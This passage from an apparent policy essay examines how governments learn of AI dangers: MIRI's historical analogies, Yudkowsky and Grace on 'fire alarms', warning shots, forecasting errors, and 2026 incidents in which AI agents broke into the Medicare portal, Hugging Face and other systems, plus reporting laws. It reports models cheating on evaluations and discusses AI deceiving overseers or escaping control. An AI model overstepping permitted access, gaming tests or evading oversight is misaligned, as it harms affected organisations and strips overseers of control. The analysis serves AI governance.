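Christiano and the cryptographer Wei Dai disagree about whether developers will get enough practice at controlling AI. Christiano expects each difficult control problem to follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. Companies would also have commercial reasons to solve these problems, since a system they cannot control is less useful. Dai expects that some AI will eventually become intelligent enough to escape its controls, even after steady progress in safety. Leaders might then rush to slow development, but probably too late. Competent leaders can learn as they go if methods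 that work on weaker systems keep working on stronger ones, but earlier successes will have made them too confident if those methods suddenly fail at some level of ability.

Muehlhauser answered his own question "probably not". He expected leaders to fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, or to take inadequate measures. His collection of opinions was not a representative survey, and he did not offer it as strong evidence.

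### MIRI's search for parallels

In 2013 MIRI asked Sinick to look for historical evidence, and its *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarises what he found. He and Muehlhauser chose six features they expected the arrival of AGI to have, then checked how many of those features past events shared. The table gives the two cases they compared feature by feature.

| Expected feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
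|---|---|---|
| It may become a threat at a somewhat unpredictable time | Yes, although financial crises recur | No, the disease was thousands of years old |
| The world may have very little experience of it | New in scale, in some ways, but not in kind | Some countries had eliminated smallpox, but nobody had eradicated a disease worldwide |
| A good outcome may require difficult global coordination | Coordination was difficult, but mostly national | Yes, but of a different kind |
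| Preparation may require much careful work in advance | Not established | Yes, but most of it came before the campaign |
| Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve it | Probably some, to protect their reputations | Countries could save the cost of vaccination |
| Failure would be a global disaster and success would benefit humanity | Smaller, but closer in scale than the other risks studied | Yes, about 2 million people a year were dying by 1966 |

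The financial crisis gave MIRI the most cause for concern. A recession hurts most businesses and workers, including many people in power, yet those in power did not recognise the danger and prevent it. Senior officials, including Lawrence Summers, ignored warnings from Brooksley Born, an American financial regulator, about excessive borrowing. No agency was responsible for some of the risks, so each could assume that another was handling them. Sinick concluded that the crisis was "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully.

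MIRI thought climate change would be less informative, because its harm falls mainly on poor people in poor countries, which gives policy-makers elsewhere less reason to act. It also set aside solar storms, which can damage satellites and power grids. The highest estimate of expected losses from these storms was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion.

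The response to ozone depletion looked more encouraging, because governments may have acted surprisingly fast after the discovery that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then in common use, were destroying the ozone layer. But Sinick had summarised only the first 100 pages of one book on the subject, and people disagree about whether governments acted soon enough. The Cuban missile crisis was more worrying, since leaders had the strongest possible reasons to avoid nuclear war and still made many poor decisions. Sinick thought this was evidence against leaders handling AI well even if the chance of full-scale war had been only about 1 per cent.

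MIRI called several of these investigations shallow and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Its account of the financial crisis relied on one book, by Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The comparison is also somewhat circular. MIRI excluded climate change and solar storms partly because it considered AI much more dangerous, but leaders will respond to the danger they perceive. If they think AI is no more dangerous than a solar storm, how they treat solar storms is highly relevant.

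MIRI listed recombinant DNA among the cases worth studying next. Including it would have made the record look better, because the biologists paused their work. But an AI company that pauses may lose customers and investors to its competitors, a risk the biologists did not face.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that AGI would have no "fire alarm", meaning no event before AGI itself that would make everyone see that it was acceptable to be alarmed. He based this on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent in the wall. According to Yudkowsky's summary, which Katja Grace (2021) quotes in her reply to him, 75 per cent of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When three students sat together, nobody reported it in five of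 the eight groups, even when it made them cough. Of the students who each sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10 per cent reported it.

If each student in a group of three had acted independently, with a 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have reported it in about 98 per cent of groups. Only 38 per cent of the groups did. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Part of the difference may be due to attention, since students in groups took longer to notice the smoke.

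Yudkowsky's explanation is that people do not want to look frightened. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only people who are also trying to look calm. Latané and Darley preferred the slightly different explanation that people take others' calm as evidence that there is no danger. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially safe to leave. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false.

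He thinks every sign of approaching AGI will be open to dispute, partly because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, observers learned something about computers, but they also learned that chess required less general intelligence than many had supposed. After each new success, sceptics can say that the task needed less intelligence than people had thought, and they will sometimes be right.

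Yudkowsky also doubts that people who intend to act later have a plan for doing so. He borrows an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would wait until it was close to start preparing. Someone who has worked out that preparation can wait should be able to say what has to happen and when. Yudkowsky suspects that most people who say "later" can't do this and will still be saying "later" next year.

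Some of his predictions can now be checked. He imagined future sceptics pointing out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation or write a computer-science paper. AI systems now do both, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is, as he expected. He also expected prominent heads of AI laboratories to keep dismissing the danger. Some still do, but others now warn about it, so respectable people can express alarm more easily than he foresaw.

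Grace, an AI researcher, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thinks he is wrong about alarms. She cites a filmed rerun of the experiment in which a fire alarm also rang. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed where they were. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store. All ten people who died were in the restaurant, and some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. She is not sure how well the evidence supports this explanation, but the examples show that an alarm doesn't reliably get a group to act.

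In her view, people usually escape danger without such a signal. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first, which makes it easier for others to follow. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but does not stop it. According to a summary of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, an alarm can also give cautious people an excuse to leave, or supply an authority for leaving. Other things can partly serve the same purpose. For instance, a worried official can cite a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent, rather than relying on his own fear. The summary adds that climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA, Covid-19 and nuclear weapons all led to considerable caution without a single moment when worry became acceptable.

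The biologists who paused their research in 1974 did so before any accident had happened, which supports Grace's view. The history of nuclear weapons supports it less clearly, because Stalin fully committed to building them only after Hiroshima. By then the technology had arrived, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that nothing earlier would be enough to make leaders act.

Grace and Yudkowsky's remaining disagreement is largely about speed. A group that reacts slowly may still react in time if the evidence builds up over decades, but it will be too late if AI goes from a debatable risk to an actual danger within months. Grace recommends that people correct for their own reluctance to seem afraid and look for ways to reduce that reluctance in public discussion, which would help in either case.

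### Whether an accident would help

Some people expect that a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to alarm governments but small enough to survive, will prompt leaders to act.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this hope in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, and that a survivable disaster would almost certainly involve a much weaker system. People might therefore learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they had to hurry to build better defences.

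A failed attempt might also look too feeble to frighten anyone. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares it to a small child making threats. People can also draw opposite conclusions from a near miss. Some Cold War scholars see the times commanders almost launched nuclear weapons as proof of great danger, while others note that no war followed and conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

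*Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines several possible warning shots, including pandemics caused by AI, military uses and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It considers it quite plausible that none would produce an appropriate response, and therefore urges governments to act without waiting for one. *Preparing for a warning shot* instead recommends that researchers decide in advance how to interpret and respond to partial or ambiguous signals, which it considers increasingly plausible. It does not claim that warning shots are likely or that they would be enough by themselves.

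There is also a moral objection to relying on an accident. *Warning shots* imagines telling the public that experts knew of the risk but thought people too stupid to understand it until some of them had died. A reader replied that the essay relied too much on the public and leaders accepting the danger through logic alone.

Earlier cases give the pessimists some support. The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, whose cause the authorities hid, did not end the Soviet weapons programme, and much of the rapid action after Sputnik was a response to a missile gap that did not exist. An accident can push leaders to act without making clear what they should do. Accidents are more useful if investigators can establish the cause quickly and officials already have sensible measures ready. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, have begun to provide evidence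 on this, although the political reaction has been mixed.

### Whether experts can supply the warning

If leaders can rely on neither an alarm nor an accident, they might ask experts how much time they have. The answers have been unreliable, partly because they depend on how the question is worded. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. One group's combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that within 121 years machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Another group answered nearly the same question about every *task*, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance within 44 years.

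The researchers in the first group had already given dates for several specific jobs, which may have led them to put the last job much later. Even so, the 77-year difference came from how the survey asked the question. An official who saw only the first group's answer would probably do nothing, while one who saw only the second group's answer might start planning.

Experts can also struggle to make precise forecasts, even over short periods. At a conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that no system would reach 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best results were then about 50 to 60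 per cent. Within months, a new result reached about 70 per cent, still below the predicted limit. The anecdote comes from one side of the debate, but it suggests that some confident statements about distant dates have no detailed model behind them.

Recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions, published a forecast that AI would score 14 per cent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. AI scored 33 per cent. But this is only one test, and programming contests have clear rules and checkable answers, so the result does not show that experts are underestimating AI's effect on ordinary work by the same amount.

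*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and rapidly becoming superhuman. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measured progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed two years away would take about three. An error of one year matters much less to a government that would need five years to respond than to a company planning a product.

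These two results cannot show whether experts are generally too cautious or too excitable, so a leader can't correct expert forecasts just by adding or subtracting a few years. It makes more sense to ask which measures would be worth taking across the whole range of dates that serious forecasters give.

The strongest case for discounting the more dramatic warnings is that AI will keep improving but its effects will probably take decades to spread, as those of electricity did. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). After a better method is invented, companies have to turn it into reliable products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the machinery and the work around them, which took decades.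 Caution and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust forecasts that rely heavily on test scores. Passing a bar exam does not show that an AI can do a lawyer's job, most of which is harder to measure. They therefore recommend making societies more resilient, so that they can better absorb and recover from many kinds of harm. They oppose drastic restrictions designed for a superintelligence that may never exist, partly because these could concentrate power in a few companies or governments.

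Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly through the economy is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment. It is less reassuring about attacks and loss of control, because a criminal needs only one capable system and a developer can run a dangerous one before any customer has adopted it. They point out that defenders can use AI too, but a hospital or water company may take years to install what an attacker can use immediately.

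*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) questions whether technical experts are the right people to ask about AI's future. It divides the debate into those who think continued AI development is bound to transform society and those who doubt it. It argues that the two sides disagree largely about history and philosophy, including whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and what course technologies usually take. Knowing how to train a model gives a researcher no special authority on the last two questions. The study places the heavier burden of proof on those who predict transformation and argues that people from other fields should count as experts.

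Critics are right to object when people treat a laboratory director's predicted date for AGI as a measurement. But historians also have no reliable way to predict when an invention will arrive, and engineers are better placed to say what a system can do now. A government can ask engineers to test current systems and a wider group to judge how society might respond, without expecting either to predict a date.

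*Making AI Inevitable* also warns that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to achieve it first, much as belief in the missile gap sped up American missile-building. A government told that AGI is near may respond by making AI safer, or it may pay its own companies to build AGI faster, which would leave less time for safety work.

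## How governments learn what AI developers know, 2025–2026

AI is now too prominent for any government to overlook, but a government can still fail to learn about a particular capability, a company's internal use of a model, an accident, or a foreign programme. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually hold the evidence of the first three, and several events of 2026 show how long it took to reach people outside the companies.

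Developers learn what a model can do first because they have it before anyone else can use it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most skilled users of their own models. They also expect developers to run these models with fewer safeguards than customers get, especially when testing capabilities. If companies use their best systems to speed up their own research, Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to widen. Outsiders would then judge the state of the art from products that lag behind it.

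### How long a capability stays private

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May, so outsiders waited between 38 and 68 days for it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. It estimated Mythos's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly all of the longest tasks, the test can give only a lower bound. An official who relied on the chart would have known that Mythos was better than earlier models but not by how much.

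Cheating by models makes the measurements even harder. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's report that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model, asked to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. Testers therefore have to count a model's answers and also check how it reached them, which takes longer.

OpenAI gave earlier notice of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" cyber capability, the top level on its own scale, and it began giving selected customers access on 3 September. Fortune (2026) points out that the announcement came less than a month after the company learned that its models had attacked another firm. Governments and companies had 27 days to prepare, enough time to restrict access or patch a known flaw but far too little to replace a hospital's old software. The 27 days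 do not include any time before the announcement when OpenAI already suspected what Astra could do.

OpenAI's mathematics model is harder for outsiders to judge. In September the company claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Mathematicians can check the proofs, and many are in a form that a computer can verify. But outsiders can't give the model their own problems, so they can't find out how often it fails or what else it can do. A government worried that the same ability might help break codes would have to ask OpenAI.

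These delays are much shorter than the years by which the CIA misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb. But delays matter more in AI because companies release a new leading model every few months, so a result can be out of date soon after the public sees it.

### The incidents of 2026

When an accident happens, the developer has the records first but may not know what is in them. Most of the incidents that came to light in 2026 involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision. During training or testing, these agents reached external computers they had no permission to use. The table gives the main dates, and those for the Medicare case are in Australian time. A dash means the accounts give no clear date.

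| Incident | Event | Developer discovers it | A government hears | The public hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 28 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | July, from Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI, German website | May | – | – | September, from Reuters |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July |
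| Anthropic, US visa forms | May and August | – | By October, from Anthropic | October |

The Medicare case is the easiest to follow because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an experimental OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieved non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, after searching billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the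 incident nine days after the email.

The news therefore took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office from the portal. More than half of that delay, 54 days, passed before OpenAI found the incident. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and the Australian government took the last 9. The email to a general inbox resembles an FBI agent's 2015 call to the Democratic National Committee, which reached its help desk.

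Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thought it better to give notice with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records, so the 83-day delay in telling the agency probably did little damage. The same delay could have done more damage if the agent had taken patient records or disabled a payment system.

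Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The agents attacked most heavily between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the platform the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it admitted this publicly a day later. The company later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

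It is less clear when the US government learned of the attack. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement. The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had also told federal authorities, but the FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House cyber office had replied by publication.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's admission, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents went back to April. In the visa case, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form instead submitted 20 incomplete applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none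 of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

These dates come from cases that somebody eventually found and disclosed, so they are little guide to how many others there are. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search some 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. The expense suggests why no government could do this search from outside, even with a legal right to the records.

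### What a company's own account leaves out

The Medicare correspondence shows one problem with relying on developers for the facts. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. The company apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online's summary of that statement, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. But Services Australia began its investigation with a description that omitted the stolen credentials, which a security team urgently needs to know about because they can let an intruder back in.

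OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis in August, based on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The two organisations established that about 700 agents took part, and corrected the common account that the agents were looking for the answers to a test.

But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether people at OpenAI had missed or ignored a warning. OpenAI's own 37-page report omitted the exact instructions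 the company had given the agents, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the behaviour would recur under ordinary conditions.

Arnold and Llerena also warn that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI has the longest list of known incidents, but it has also described a very large search for them. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a short list has safer models or has searched less thoroughly.

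### The duty to report

California passed the first American law meant to get such information to a government. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send the office periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries may be the more valuable part, since the state could learn from them about a model that no customer has used. But the law leaves the method to the companies, setting no particular standards and requiring them only to explain whether and how they manage such risks, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

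Arnold and Llerena explain that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define an incident in the same way. The definition is narrow and has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A government would hear about most such events anyway. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the episode shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

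The Hugging Face attack may have met some of these conditions, but probably not all. It happened during a test of hacking ability, though nobody had designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. Whether the agents deceived OpenAI depends on what counts as deception by a machine. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to show, because the attack injured nobody and cost little. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The legal test is partly circular, because a developer has to complete much of an investigation before it knows whether it must file the report that would let the state start its own investigation.

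The office defends the narrow definition by arguing that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. This is a fair point, because officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may miss an important one. To avoid this, Arnold and Llerena propose that developers file a short notice for anything unexpected that reveals an advanced capability or a security failure, and a detailed report only for the worst cases. In urgent incidents, the developer could send the short notice first and the details once it had contained the problem. Kwon drew a similar lesson from the Medicare case.

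A shorter deadline would help less than a wider definition of a reportable incident. If the Medicare incident had been reportable to California within 15 days of discovery, OpenAI would have had until 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia but still 69 days after the event. New York's 72-hour limit, which takes effect in January 2027, would have brought the deadline forward only to 15 August. The largest delay came before discovery, which a reporting deadline would not shorten. OpenAI itself proposed a remedy in August, when it asked California to make developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed a stricter bill in 2024.

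Outsiders also can't easily check whether developers obey the law. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but exempts the reports from public-records requests. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Confidentiality is reasonable because companies will write more candidly if competitors and hackers can't read their reports, but someone independent then has to read them for the public.

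*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the California law as a way out of a dilemma in which officials who act early may lock in bad rules and officials who wait may be too late. Under the law, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. So far, disclosure has advanced further than verification. The report concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation system and fuller information on serious incidents. One of its writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic.

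The European Union's AI Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models wherever they are based, if they sell in Europe. They must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay, and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation. The notification duty can apply before the model is finished, so it gives earlier notice than the American laws do, although computation is only a rough guide to the model's capabilities. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Arnold and Llerena point out that some American state laws restrict officials from passing on what companies tell them about internal use, while the EU may share what it learns with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements. The US federal government could therefore conceivably learn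 about a Californian company from the EU.

### Testing before release

Government institutes can find out what a model does without relying on the developer's description. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models from the leading companies. According to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), the institute's experts told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in late November 2026 that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This was only a strategic warning, but the prime minister was the person most able to act on it.

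The institute depends on companies to give it access, and so do American testers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced on 10 November, that would make a review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days for the review, which could be extended by another 30, and the company could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

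Thirty days may be enough to look for known dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon. It is a short time to discover abilities that nobody thought to test for, particularly if the standard tests have stopped working on the best models. A review before release also cannot cover a model that the company never intends to release. The bill would not have stopped the internal experimental model that entered the Medicare portal or the unreleased research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

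Other federal proposals have similar gaps. A House bill in June would have required developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill, which would require incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. As written, it would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. A third bill would originally have barred states from imposing their own new reporting duties, but in November one of its sponsors proposed keeping stricter state laws.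 None of these bills had become law by late November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes interest in both parties but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government.

The White House has moved faster, though without a statute. After the visa applications became public in October, its new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Hoefer thinks this could matter more than the visa applications themselves, because arguments about AI harms will be easier to settle if everyone works from the same record. A single reporting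 address with trained staff would also have saved most of the nine days the Medicare notice spent inside the Australian government.

### Inspectors and insiders

An evaluator who works inside a company might notice a problem before anyone files a report. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Such evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors who work at American nuclear plants every day, but those inspectors are regulator employees with legal powers. An evaluator invited by a company may have to accept limits like those OpenAI set for METR and Redwood, and may have no right to take a concern to the government. The value of embedded evaluators therefore depends on terms such as which systems they may see and whom they may tell.

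Employees already have access to the models, and some of them understand the models better than any inspector could. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who finds something alarming while maintaining servers would have to rely on more general employment law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, but much of what a government would want to know, such as an unexpected jump in a model's hacking ability, is legal.

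Even employees who are protected from dismissal may not know whom to contact. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose newest model speeds up the company's research tenfold, while tests show that the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers. Some employees think this threatens national security, but they do not know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials in the scenario have heard of such dangers and consider them a low priority. The employees would then have evidence but no authority to act on it, much like Szilard when he had to find someone who knew Roosevelt.

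### Two plans for earlier warning

Wasil and colleagues propose several ways to close that gap. A government agency would regularly interview employees at frontier developers, whether or not anything had gone wrong, so that staff would get used to talking to officials. At least one hotline would have people trained to recognise an AI emergency. Government auditors would work inside the companies. A new preparedness unit would combine the information, forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president's national security advisers. The government would also write plans for particular emergencies, decide which events would activate them, and hold regular drills.

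The paper bases its argument on three hypothetical emergencies: loss of control over an AI system, a foreign state's theft of a powerful model, and the use of a public model to develop a biological weapon. It defends these as plausible rather than likely. Plans for specific scenarios can mislead, as Britain's preparations for influenza did when Covid-19 arrived. The interviews and the hotline are less exposed to this problem because they don't depend on predicting the danger correctly. They are also among the cheapest of the proposals.

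The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* concentrates on what happens to a finding after someone makes it. It divides the work among "finders" who discover a dangerous capability, "coordinators" who sort the reports and "defenders" who can act on them. For example, a company might discover that its new model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems on its own. It would report this to an office in the Commerce Department, which would pass the report to the federal cybersecurity agency. That agency would check the claim, then arrange for operators of power grids and water systems to use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before criminals have anything similar.

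Unlike an incident report, this plan would give notice of a capability before anyone had misused it. Reporting would have to be mandatory, because companies may otherwise stay silent for fear of leaks or legal liability. When the Federation wrote, developers already had to report some test results to the Commerce Department under an order by President Biden. The Federation warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

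The Federation estimated that the office would cost $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. OpenAI's search for incidents costs as much in 16 days as the office would in a year, so money is hardly the obstacle. Deciding which models to include is harder. The proposal would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that officials could lower later. At first, this would have affected only about five to ten companies. The threshold is simple to apply, but it works only if dangerous capabilities require an enormous amount of computing.

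Neither plan guarantees that anyone will act on a report. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, says that "reporting is not response" and points out that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. But the Federation's defenders would at least know in advance which kinds of report they had to handle.

### DeepSeek

None of these laws applies to a company in a rival country that does not sell its models abroad. The standard example of a foreign surprise is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by a hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that anyone could download. R1 nearly matched OpenAI's best publicly available model at mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

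Many Americans had expected China to be further behind. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. Washington had restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, which was a good reason to expect slower progress. But DeepSeek had already made its progress public. It released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, two months before the panic, and in December it published V3, the model on which R1 was built, with a detailed technical report. According to that report, the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia chips designed to comply with the original export rules and took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, or roughly $5.6 million at $2 an hour.

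Many commentators treated $5.6 million as the price of matching Silicon Valley, although DeepSeek's report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Some people who had underestimated DeepSeek's abilities therefore went on to underestimate its costs. American officials had similarly gone from underestimating the Soviet Union to overestimating it after the Soviet bomb test. Specialists who read DeepSeek's papers were much less surprised than investors. It is not publicly known whether intelligence agencies had briefed American leaders beforehand, so it is unclear whether the surprise was an intelligence failure or a warning that had not spread beyond specialists. Anyone could have collected the evidence, just as physicists in any country could have read about fission in 1939.

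DeepSeek also shows the weakness of a limit based on computing. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed to train a model by multiplying the number of its parameters in use by the number of words and word fragments it trains on, then by six. For V3 this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a thirtieth of the limit the Federation proposed, so an American company could have trained the same model without having to report it.

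If a Chinese developer were less open, analysts would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as purchases of chips and electricity. The Future Society says that no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. Such evidence still emerges sometimes. In late November 2026, ASPI's digest cited a Bloomberg report that serial numbers in Chinese filings placed restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre. Like the calcium shipped from Bitterfeld, this kind of evidence can show that a programme is larger than its rivals thought, but not what it has achieved or when it will succeed. DeepSeek's results depended partly on better methods, so an analyst who counted only its chips would probably have underestimated it.

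## What leaders did with warnings about AI, 2023–2026

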